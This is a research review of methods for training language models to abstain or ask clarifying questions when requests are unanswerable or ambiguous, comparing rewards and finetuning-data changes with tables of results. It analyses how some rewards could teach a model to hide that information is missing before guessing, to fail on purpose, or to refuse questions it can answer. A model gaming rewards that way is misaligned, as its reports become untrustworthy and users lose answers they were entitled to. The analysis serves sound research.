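reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. Abstaining is the right response to an unanswerable question. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences, it gets about 0.92.

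Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three 4B models and one 8B model on questions from AbstentionBench and a similar set of maths problems with a missing number. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the prompt warned that information might be missing. They report that SURE raised abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

They also trained the models with two simpler rewards. One gave credit only for correct responses, and the other also subtracted a little for each token beyond a set length. In the table, the first two columns cover the 4B models on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective questions and questions with false premises. The last column covers all four models on both question sets.

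| Reward | Abstained when they should | Answered correctly when they could | Tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 69% | 72% | 1,261 |
| Right responses only | 85% | 69% | 1,170 |
| Right responses, minus length | 84% | 64% | 243 |
| SURE | 77% | 72% | 591 |

The paper's title is stronger than its results support. The reward with no term for brevity raised abstention by 16 points, twice as much as SURE did, while hardly shortening the reasoning. On the maths problems, SURE gave the highest abstention rate for only one of the four models. Most of the improvement must therefore come from practice on unanswerable questions where abstaining counts as right, which all three rewards share and which also worked for Shi and colleagues. SURE's own contribution is halving the length of the reasoning without the loss of correct answers that the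 cruder length penalty causes.

SURE may also teach models that are going to guess to leave out any mention of missing information. A model that writes in sentence 10 of 40 that a number is missing and then guesses anyway earns 0.125. If it makes the same guess without mentioning the gap, the last term is zero and it earns 0.5. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether training made the models mention the gap later, and in the 4B models the first mention came at about the same point as before. A better test would be to count how often the models still mentioned the gap when they guessed wrong.

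## Rewriting the finetuning data: remove, relabel or add

Shi and colleagues made models guess less by replacing a tenth of their reinforcement learning problems with unanswerable ones. Developers can make similar changes to supervised finetuning data. If the data pairs the dog owner's request with "Give her 100 mg", they can delete the example, change the reply to "How much does she weigh?", or add other incomplete requests with questions as replies. Any of these changes may also make the model stop answering some clear requests that it used to answer.

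### Removing unfamiliar examples

If answers that a model can't predict teach it to guess, developers could leave those answers out. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, built a filter called NOVA that does this. The pretrained model writes ten responses to each instruction. NOVA measures how widely their activations spread, then uses a small language model to group the responses by meaning and find the group that best matches the response in the dataset. The score is

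familiarity = share of the ten responses in the matching group / spread of the ten responses.

One Alpaca example asks for a summary of a BBC article but supplies only a link. If another model tried this ten times, it would probably describe ten different stories, none of them matching the response in the dataset, so the score would be close to zero and the filter would remove the example. By contrast, the most familiar example in Alpaca asks for the opposite of "assured" and gives the answer "Doubtful".

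A dataset of such easy tasks would teach a model little, so Si and colleagues also rank the examples by quality, using a model trained on 3,751 examples that language experts had revised. They average the two ranks and keep the best 5%, about 2,600 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples. This removes far more of the data than the activation-based filters that Rosser and Lee tested.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, finetuned on a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4. The middle column is the percentage of correct statements in the biographies the model wrote, and the last column is its score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions.

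| Training data | Correct statements | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Best 5% by both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

The subset chosen by quality alone was just as small but hardly reduced errors, so most of NOVA's improvement must come from familiarity. But three filters by other researchers, which don't measure familiarity, reached about 47% with the same amount of data, so familiarity isn't the only thing that helps. Choosing data by familiarity alone reduced errors most but badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions.

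None of the models declined to write a single biography. NOVA made their answers more accurate without teaching them to abstain.

Si and colleagues didn't test ambiguous requests, but the formula suggests that the filter would remove only some of the examples that silently assume one meaning, and would miss those where the model already makes the same assumption. Suppose the model answers "Who played Annie?" ten times, naming one actress six times, another three times and a third once. An example that names the third actress would score low, and the filter would probably remove it. But if all ten answers name the same actress as the example, the example stays.

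Removing unfamiliar examples would also tend to remove those that teach asking. If the response in the dataset is "Which film do you mean?", a model that rarely asks will seldom match it in ten attempts. Open-ended requests would tend to be removed too, because they have many good answers. The least familiar example in Alpaca, for instance, asks for five songs for a summer party.

### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

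Developers can keep a question that the model can't answer and change its target. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the pretrained model answer every training question once and marked the ones it got wrong. In the main version of their method, each target was the correct answer followed by "I am unsure" for marked questions and "I am sure" for the rest. In another version, a phrase such as "It is not known" replaced the answer to marked questions.

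They tested the models on the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, and told the pretrained and ordinarily finetuned models that they could refuse. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each model refused.

| Model | Pretrained | Finetuned on answers only | Finetuned with "I am unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 18.9 | 5.2 | 91.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 17.0 | 34.8 | 95.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 28.0 | 12.2 | 96.6 |

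Finetuning on answers alone made two of the models refuse less often, but it made LLaMA 7B refuse about twice as often. The same happened on two other sets of unanswerable questions, so this kind of training doesn't always make a model more likely to guess.

The high refusal rates in the last column don't show how the models handle clear questions. Zhang and colleagues report results on clear questions for the version that replaced the answers. On questions about facts such as a person's citizenship, LLaMA 7B answered 44.1% and got 86.0% of those right. As shares of all the questions, these results work out as follows.

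| LLaMA 7B | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on answers only | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Finetuned with answers replaced | 37.9% | 6.2% | 55.9% |

The new targets prevented many wrong answers, but also almost as many right ones. One reason may be that the labels went out of date. The pretrained model could answer only 37.8% of the questions, but ordinary finetuning raised this to 63.7%, so the method probably taught the model to decline questions it would otherwise have learned to answer.

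Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusing is a general skill that carries over to new tasks, but *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that supervised finetuning for honesty often generalises poorly. The method has still remained popular, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) used it for that reason.

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, set a lower threshold for what counts as known. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions from Llama 2 Chat 13B and changed the target answer to an apology only if all ten were wrong. The trained model declined 47.7% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong and 9.9% of those it had answered correctly before training. When they instead used all ten samples as separate training examples, replacing each wrong answer with an apology, these figures rose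 to 67.7% and 15.9%.

They also trained a copy with the true answers to the unknown questions, which made up about a quarter of the data. That copy never declined to answer. On 1,000 questions that the original model had answered correctly, it got 87.7% right, compared with 95.9% for the copy that learned to apologise. Both copies trained on the same questions, so the unknown answers must have caused the difference. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned a habit of guessing or whether new facts overwrote old ones, as Kaplan and colleagues found in similar cases.

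"I don't know" is a poor target for an ambiguous question, because the model may be able to answer every reading of it. Yang and colleagues set this problem aside and tested only on the clear questions from AmbigQA.

### Replacing answers with a request to clarify

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, adapted relabelling to ambiguous questions. Their method, called APA, looks for questions that are ambiguous to the particular model being trained. It has four steps:

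1. The model answers AmbigQA's 10,036 training questions. It passes if it answers a clear question correctly or asks for clarification of an ambiguous one.
2. The model rewrites each question it failed, adding details that would make it specific. It repeats the question unchanged if it seems clear.
3. If the rewrite is sufficiently easier to predict than the original, the question counts as ambiguous and gets a request for clarification as its new target.
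4. Finetuning uses these questions together with an equal number that the model passed.

For example, the model turned "How many pages in a brave new world?" into a question about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. The new target was "Your question is ambiguous. Which edition of the book are you interested in?" A model without information about different editions would have left the question unchanged and would not have learned to ask for clarification.

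The third step compares the average entropy of the two questions, H, which measures how uncertain the model is about each successive token:

information gain = H(original question) − H(rewritten question)

A question counts as ambiguous if the gain is above 0.1. This measure is rough because adding predictable words lowers the average entropy even if they don't resolve any ambiguity. Suppose a question has eight tokens with an average entropy of 3.0, and the model adds four at the end with an average of 0.6. The average falls to (24 + 2.4)/12 = 2.2, a gain of 0.8, though the original tokens are no easier to predict. The selection may therefore depend largely on whether the model chose to rewrite the question at all in the second step.

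Kim and colleagues built three test sets, AmbigTriviaQA, AmbigWebQuestions and AmbigFreebaseQA, each with 500 ambiguous and 500 clear questions. They had GPT-4o make clear trivia questions vague, and GPT-4o and then human annotators checked the results. The table averages Llama 2 7B's scores over all three sets. The score for ambiguous questions is high only if the model asks for clarification on most of them and on few clear ones. The score for clear questions rises with correct answers and falls with both unnecessary requests for clarification and direct answers to ambiguous questions.

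| Method | Training examples | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0 | 40.9 | 0 |
| Prompt that mentions ambiguity | 0 | 31.0 | 69.1 |
| Human labels, whole dataset | 10,036 | 56.2 | 75.1 |
| Human labels, ambiguous questions with the least certain answers | 3,088 | 57.8 | 78.2 |
| APA, specific requests | 3,088 | 59.9 | 79.1 |
| APA, stock requests | 3,088 | 61.8 | 78.9 |

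A model that asked about everything would score 66.7 on the ambiguous questions, since it would identify all of them and half of its requests for clarification would be justified. The prompt that mentions ambiguity scores little better. APA is clearly better, but most of its advantage comes from finetuning of any kind. APA beats the best selection of human-labelled examples by only about a point on ambiguous questions and by two to four on clear ones.

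The scores for clear questions look as if the trained models answer more of them correctly, but this doesn't follow. If c is the number of correct answers to the 500 clear questions, the score is

2c / (number of direct answers + 500).

On AmbigTriviaQA, the untrained model scored 47.7. If it answered all 1,000 questions directly, it got about 358 of the clear ones right. The model trained to write specific requests scored 59.3. If it gave 500 direct answers, it would need only 296 correct ones to reach that score. The score can therefore rise even when a model answers fewer clear questions correctly. Kim and colleagues checked for over-asking more directly by counting the clear questions that a model answered correctly before training but asked for clarification on afterwards. Among the trained methods, APA had the lowest rate of such questions.

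Kim and colleagues got better results from examples that were ambiguous to the model than from examples chosen by human labels alone. When they replaced APA's ambiguous examples with random ones that people had labelled ambiguous, the score on AmbigTriviaQA's ambiguous questions fell from 75.7 to 72.1. Human-labelled examples with the lowest information gain scored lower still, at 70.3. The order was the same on the three other test sets they tried. Training on clarification requests seems to help less when the model can't detect the ambiguity that prompted them, as with Kang and colleagues' random "I don't know" labels.

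APA reduces the number of training examples but not the amount of annotation. It finetuned Llama 2 7B on 3,088 examples and Mistral 7B on 1,382, but it needed labels for all 10,036 questions to identify the ones each model failed.

The tests also barely measure how useful a request for clarification is. Kim and colleagues counted any reply as one if it contained a phrase such as "ambiguous", "unclear" or "not sure". "Can you clarify your question?" therefore scored as well as a question about editions, though it leaves the user to work out what is missing.

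### Adding incomplete requests

A dataset that contains no vague requests has nothing to relabel, so developers have to write some. The CoCoNot prompts in Tülu 3's finetuning data and the incomplete tool requests that Ross and colleagues created are both additions of this kind. Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) did the same for programming on a larger scale in *ClarifyCoder*. They took 10,000 problems and had Google's Gemini make each one ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Gemini then compared each new version with the original and wrote questions that would recover what was lost. They finetuned DeepSeek Coder 7B on the resulting 29,896 examples.

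One test problem describes a function that "returns True if there are two distinct elements in the list that", and the description ends there. The original model wrote code that returns True if any number appears twice, a condition it made up. The trained model identified the description as incomplete and asked what the function should return if there are two distinct elements. This is better than inventing a condition, but the description already gives the return value. What it leaves out is the condition the two elements must meet.

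The table gives the results in per cent. The model learned to reproduce both the problems and the clarifying questions in the middle column, but only the clarifying questions in the last column.

| Measure | Original model | Trained on problems and questions | Trained on questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about flawed problems | 24.1 | 57.4 | 63.6 |
| Asked a good question about them | 21.3 | 47.7 | 51.9 |
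| Solved them after clarification | 42.0 | 35.3 | 29.4 |
| Solved clear problems | 73.6 | 73.0 | 74.9 |

After training, the model asked much more often, but its questions didn't get better. The share of questions that were good (the second row divided by the first) was 88% for the original model, compared with 83% and 82% after training.

The last row is surprising because the model's success rate didn't fall, even though its training examples were all flawed problems with questions as replies. We might expect that training to make the model ask about everything, and asking instead of writing code for clear problems would have lowered its success rate. The prompt may explain the result. Every training example came with an instruction to either ask a question or write code, and the model may have learned to ask mainly when given that instruction. Wu and colleagues don't report how often it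 asked about clear problems, which would settle the matter.

They also tried mixing the new examples with ordinary programming problems. With 2,191 clarifying examples, a fifth of the mixture, the model asked for clarification on 43.4% of the flawed problems. This mixture achieved more than half of the full set's improvement with less than a tenth of its clarifying examples. Together with APA's results, this suggests that a few thousand examples are enough to change how often a model of this size asks. In reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues needed a similar number, about 4,000 unanswerable problems.

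The model that most often asked questions solved the fewest flawed coding problems, even after receiving answers. Wu and colleagues had trained it on examples that end with the question, so it never practised using the reply.

### Using the user's reply

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, measured separately whether a model asks when it should and whether it then gives the right answer. They finetuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, a collection of conversations about companies' financial tables. In one conversation, the user asks for the percentage change in net sales between 2018 and 2019 but doesn't name a product, so the model should ask which one. When the user says "Frozen Kefir", the model has to find sales of 1,434 and 1,617 in the table and calculate (1,617 − 1,434)/1,434, or 12.8%.

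GPT-4o played the user. It gave the dataset's reply if the model's question meant the same as the one in the dataset, and otherwise answered "irrelevant". The table shows how often the models took the right action on clear and ambiguous requests, and how often their final answer was correct when they did.

| Model | Clear: answered directly | Clear: correct | Ambiguous: asked | Ambiguous: correct |
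|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before | 99.9% | 31.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Llama after | 98.7% | 38.0% | 68.1% | 28.4% |
| Qwen before | 97.3% | 23.5% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Qwen after | 99.1% | 35.7% | 71.3% | 18.0% |

Finetuning taught both models to ask for clarification without asking many unnecessary questions. Afterwards, Llama asked for clarification on 1.3% of clear requests, and Qwen did so on fewer than before. PACIFIC mixes clear and ambiguous requests in the same conversations, so the training examples showed both when to ask and when not to.

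The models' final answers were still mostly wrong. Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of ambiguous requests that ended in a correct answer, which was 0.681 × 0.284 ≈ 19% for Llama and 13% for Qwen. Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is now the bottleneck.

That conclusion is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. If Llama asked about every ambiguous request but answered no better than it does now, it would get 28% of them right. If it asked as often as it does now but answered clarified requests as accurately as clear ones, it would get 26%. For Qwen, the same two changes would give 18% and 25%. Both models also got more than 60% of the clear requests wrong, so part of the problem is that they are bad at reading tables and doing arithmetic.

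Bad questions can also lower the accuracy after asking, as can bad answers. A model that asks for the year when the product is missing gets the reply "irrelevant" and will probably fail, even if it can do the calculation. Su and Healey could have separated the two by giving the models the dataset's own question and reply and scoring only the final answer.

Adding one invented exchange to each training conversation raised Llama's accuracy over all requests from 34% to 38%, and adding eight more raised it only another 2 points. The proportion of clarifying exchanges among the additions hardly mattered. With three added exchanges per conversation, Llama asked for clarification on about 75% to 80% of ambiguous requests and answered about 98% of clear ones directly, whether clarifying exchanges made up a tenth of them or nine tenths.

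The proportion mattered in the earlier calculation about the dog's weight only because identical requests had different replies. In Su and Healey's data, ambiguous requests consistently get questions and clear ones get answers, so the model can tell the two kinds of request apart whatever their proportion.

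## Rewards that pay for a good question

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to ask, but simple rewards often reinforce the wrong behavior. Shi and colleagues, for example, rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" but not for asking a question.

Rewarding abstention can also make a model stop answering questions it could answer correctly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical exam questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for abstaining.

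| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite 2B: right | Granite 2B: abstained | Qwen 4B: right | Qwen 4B: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 7% | 60% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 48% | 41% |

Granite was right 46.8% of the time before training, so its average reward for answering was 0.468 − 0.532 = −0.064. If the reward for abstaining is higher than that, declining every question earns more than answering every question. Qwen's average reward for answering was 0.35, which may be why it kept answering when the reward for abstaining was 0.3. But its rates of right and wrong answers each fell by about 17 percentage points compared with the untrained model given the same options.

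Rewarding questions can teach a model to ask when it doesn't need to. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed details from exam questions and trained a 7B Qwen model to ask for them. The reward was 1 for a question that covered everything missing, -0.8 for one that covered none of it, and -2 for answering too early. Accuracy on incomplete questions rose from 33% to 62%. However, every training request had something missing, so the model never practised answering a complete one straight away.

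On a separate set of clear tasks, the share that the model answered without asking a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. There were probably only eight such tasks, since all the reported shares are multiples of 12.5%. The evidence is firmer for a second model, which Zhao and colleagues trained to correct users' false claims. It asked at least one unnecessary question in 46% of 400 conversations involving such claims.

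### The two signals in CIGAsk

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, designed a reward called CIGAsk to teach a model when to ask and what to ask. They trained Qwen2.5 models mainly on PACIFIC, the dataset of conversations about financial tables that Su and Healey also used. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the user's intended meaning. The model can ask up to three questions before it answers, and the basic reward is a score from 0 to 1 for how much its answer overlaps with the correct one.

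The first signal is a bonus at the end of the conversation. It depends on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous and whether the model asked a question.

| Request | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Training compares several attempts at the same request, so what matters is the difference within each row. Asking gains 0.6 on an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 on a clear one. If a request has a chance a of being ambiguous, asking gains on average

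0.6a − 0.3(1 − a),

which is positive when a is above 1/3. If the model also earned 0.3 for not asking about a clear request, the threshold would be 1/2. Leaving out that payment therefore makes the model readier to ask. *PACT* (2026), a method for robot assistants, does pay for correctly not asking, but it penalises missed questions heavily. Its threshold is (1 + c)/3, where c is the cost of asking, so it ends up close to CIGAsk's.

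The bonus treats all questions alike. The second signal, called counterfactual information gain, judges each question by its effect, much as Zhang and colleagues' double-turn labels do. A frozen copy of the model reads the conversation with and without the user's reply, and the question earns

credit = 0.3 × [log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply)].

Li and colleagues keep the difference in brackets between −0.5 and 2. A question earns credit only if the reply makes the correct answer more likely.

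In one PACIFIC example, a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user means 2019, so the answer is 73,260. A model that was only prompted to clarify asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model answered 131,028, apparently by adding the figures for both years. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

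Suppose the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.3 without the reply and 0.9 with a reply that gives the year. The credit is then 0.3 × ln 3 ≈ 0.33. A reply that only repeats the request gets a credit of about 0.

| First move | Final answer | Overlap | Bonus | Credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period | 73,260 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.63 |
| Asks for more context | 131,028 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
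| Answers at once | 131,028 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Answers at once and is lucky | 73,260 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

A lucky guess still earns more than a useless question, but less than a good question. In training, Li and colleagues apply the overlap and the bonus to everything the model wrote, but apply the credit only to the question that earned it. Ordinary GRPO would reward a good question and a pointless one equally if both were in the same conversation.

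### What the signals achieved

The table gives results for the 7B model on PACIFIC. The last four rows all use reinforcement learning.

| Method | Average overlap | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt: always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt: choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Supervised finetuning | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
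| Neither signal | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Credit only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk (both) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus clearly does the most to make the model ask. The credit makes the questions more useful. After the model asked a question, its average overlap was 0.768 with the credit and 0.700 without it. The credit mattered far more for the 3B model, whose answers after a question were almost all wrong without it. Freezing the copy of the model that calculates the credit also mattered. When the model in training scored its own questions, overlap fell to 0.607 and the model asked questions on only 23.3% of ambiguous requests.

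Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. In 1,000 requests, the trained model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about six in ten of the requests it asked about would need no question. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the model as selective. The reward may not be the cause of this over-asking, because Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same recipe, asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference could be due to the base model or to chance.

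The comparison with supervised finetuning is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues' finetuned model, trained on about 1,300 conversations, never asked a question. But Su and Healey finetuned the 7B version of Qwen2.5 on PACIFIC, and it learned to ask about most ambiguous requests and hardly any clear ones. Reinforcement learning evidently isn't needed to teach a model when to ask, though it may help the model use the user's reply.

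In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) reached a similar result with a shopping game. The user refers to an item such as a jacket, and the model has a list of items the user could mean. The model gains 1 point for a right answer, and loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.1 for each question. Before finetuning, the model asked something on 51.9% of clear requests, though most of its questions were offers of further help, and it received less reward than a model that never asked. After finetuning on the best decision at each step, it asked about every ambiguous request and no clear ones, for an average reward of 0.938. Further training with GRPO didn't improve it, and in one of five runs the model stopped asking second questions.

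A third method did slightly better, at 0.940. It froze the finetuned model and used reinforcement learning only to train a small component that chooses whether to ask or answer. But the game makes the first decision easy, because the list for a clear request has only one item.

### Other ways to score a question

CIGAsk scores a question only after a simulated user has replied to it. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to score the question itself for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. The model being trained also earned a point for placing its reasoning and its question between the right markers, but nothing for completing the user's task. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks such as booking trains and restaurants, then tested it with a simulated user.

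| Method | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Supervised finetuning | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |

The improvement over prompting is large, but DPO did almost as well by training on pairs of conversations, one in which the model clarified and succeeded and one in which it didn't clarify and failed. The half-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the results don't show that scoring questions with a judge is better than training on such pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training data, judged the questions and played the user, so questions that suit Claude may work less well on people.

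SpeakRL doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, and a reply without a question can earn only part of the point for format. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could teach a model to ask repetitive questions. Conversations became shorter in their tests, so this doesn't seem to have happened, but they don't report how often the model asked about clear requests.

*Abstain-R1* rewards a model for abstaining on unanswerable problems and naming what is missing. One such problem asks for x² + y without defining y. The model receives 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a verifier model judges that its explanation identifies the gap. On answerable problems, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" −1. About 30% of the training problems were unanswerable problems from Shi and colleagues' SUM dataset.

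The model was a 3B version of Qwen2.5, first finetuned on 4,600 examples. The table shows how it did when parts of the training were left out.

| Training | Abstained on unanswerable | Also named the gap | Right on answerable | Wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Finetuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 53.3% | 12.5% |
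| Both, no reward for naming the gap | 64.5% | 50.2% | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| Both, full reward | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |

Rewarding the model for naming what was missing added only about five points. Finetuning had a much larger effect, and without it the model rarely named what was missing, even though doing so earned a high reward. This fits Kang and colleagues' experiments, which also began with finetuning so that the model already abstained sometimes and the reward could reinforce it.

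The −1 penalty for abstaining on an answerable problem had a larger effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem if it is answerable and, when it abstains, an 80% chance of correctly identifying the missing information. Without the penalty, it should abstain when the problem is more than 37% likely to be unanswerable. The penalty raises that threshold to 64%. When *Abstain-R1* removed the penalty, wrong abstentions rose from 20.4% to 36.2% and accuracy fell to 46.1%.

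*Abstain-R1* excludes requests whose meaning is unclear, and no user replies to the model's explanations. A model trained this way might usefully tell the dog's owner that the dog's weight is missing, but the training doesn't teach it to calculate the dose when she replies.

### When every attempt abstains

All of these rewards can train a model only if its attempts at the same question differ. Once every attempt is "I don't know", GRPO has nothing to strengthen, as happened in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −4.5 and abstaining 0. Eight abstentions then score 0 each, which is also the group's average. Raising the score for abstaining to 0.3 wouldn't help, because the average would rise to 0.3 too. Even if the model still answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no answer.

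*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model gets into this state even when it knows many of the answers. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. With the same rewards, an answer is worth 0.45 on average for the first kind and −3.4 for the second, so the model should answer only the first kind. But if both decisions depend on the same internal signal, the large losses on hard questions make the model less likely to answer any question. As it answers fewer questions, its average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

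Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5B Qwen model, using 500 questions it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. This shows that the hard questions caused the collapse, though they had deliberately chosen a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points.

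Developers usually add a penalty to pull the model back when it drifts from the original, but this pull weakens along with the push from the reward. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering, and this factor falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Discarding groups with identical scores and sampling new ones doesn't help, because the model needs ever more attempts to find a useful group. The collapse isn't always permanent, since a 7B model that stopped answering within ten steps recovered after more than 6,000.

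Another approach, *TIAR*, adjusts the incentive to abstain according to how often the other attempts succeed. It strengthens the incentive if one of four answers in a group is right and weakens it if three are. It beat a fixed reward on only 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 sets of questions. It also makes no adjustment when every attempt abstains, so it can't correct a model that already abstains every time.

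Che and colleagues' repair is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, and its reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns 0.19 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.99 at a confidence of 0.1, so honesty pays. The 2Y is there because the rest of the formula can reward deliberate failure. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average from the rest if it reports 0.3, but it could earn 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0. With the extra term, honest effort earns 1.39.

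The deployed system shows users only answers whose confidence is at least Kalai and colleagues' threshold, L/(1 + L). With this reward, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

This repair wouldn't teach a model to ask, since a single confidence score can't distinguish an ambiguous request from an unknown fact. A reward for questions could also fail if the model never asks any during training. If all of CIGAsk's attempts at an ambiguous request give an answer without asking, each loses 0.3 and the bonus has no effect. Li and colleagues' finetuned model never asked in testing, so its training must have depended on occasional questions from random sampling.

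### From simulated users to real ones

CIGAsk's credit depends on the quality of the user's replies. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7B Qwen model as the simulated user and got nearly the same results. With a 3B model, the share of ambiguous requests that the trained model asked about fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. In a check of eight cases, only one of the 3B simulator's replies matched the intended meaning. When asked which expense the user meant, for example, it replied with research and development instead of selling and administrative costs.

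Real users are less patient than most simulated ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found simulated users more cooperative, wordier and less likely to leave than real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated users' messages, compared with 19.9% of real users'. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered information and tolerated mistakes.

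Li and colleagues' simulator is stricter than these, since it is instructed to reveal one detail at a time and to push back on vague questions, but it always replies. A model trained with a user who never leaves would probably ask too often. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. If the model has a 0.75 chance of being right when it guesses and 0.9 when it asks, asking is slightly better, with an expected score of 0.8. If one user in ten leaves instead of replying, the expected score for asking falls to 0.71 and guessing is better.

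A simulator with full information can also reward questions that a real user couldn't answer, such as asking an owner without scales how much their dog weighs. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains models to ask about software problems, partly addresses this by scoring questions on whether the complete version of the request contains the answer.

Another obstacle is that CIGAsk's bonus requires every training request to be labeled as ambiguous or clear, and nobody has labeled ordinary chat logs this way. Li and colleagues suggest using disagreement among a model's sampled answers instead, but Yang and colleagues got poor results with labels based only on disagreement between models.

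It is also unclear how well learning to ask generalizes beyond the training data. On open-domain questions from Natural Questions, the model trained on PACIFIC asked for clarification 9.4% of the time, and its accuracy was about the same as before training. Li and colleagues see this as restraint, but AmbigQA's annotators found over half of such questions ambiguous, so the model probably missed many chances to ask. A 7B model may not know the other readings of a question. Larger models know more of them but have not been tested with this reward.

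## How much asking is wanted: developers' rules, users and coding agents

Training a model to ask more often helps only if people want the questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has had a rule about this since its first version. In May 2024 the rule's heading was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025 it was "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October 2025 version added "Consider uncertainty" to the start. Both later headings add stating assumptions and place it before asking.

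### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In the October version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to look for the missing detail in the conversation or with a search, then weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should attempt the task and mention what would improve the answer, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

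| Request | Reply OpenAI wants | Reply OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and offers to cover another Rochester | Asks whether the user means New York or Minnesota |
| The roster of the Giants | Asks which of three teams, unless it remembers that the user follows one | Lists the San Francisco Giants with no sign that the user meant them |
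| A Valentine's card for a husband | Asks about tone and shared memories | Writes a generic card |
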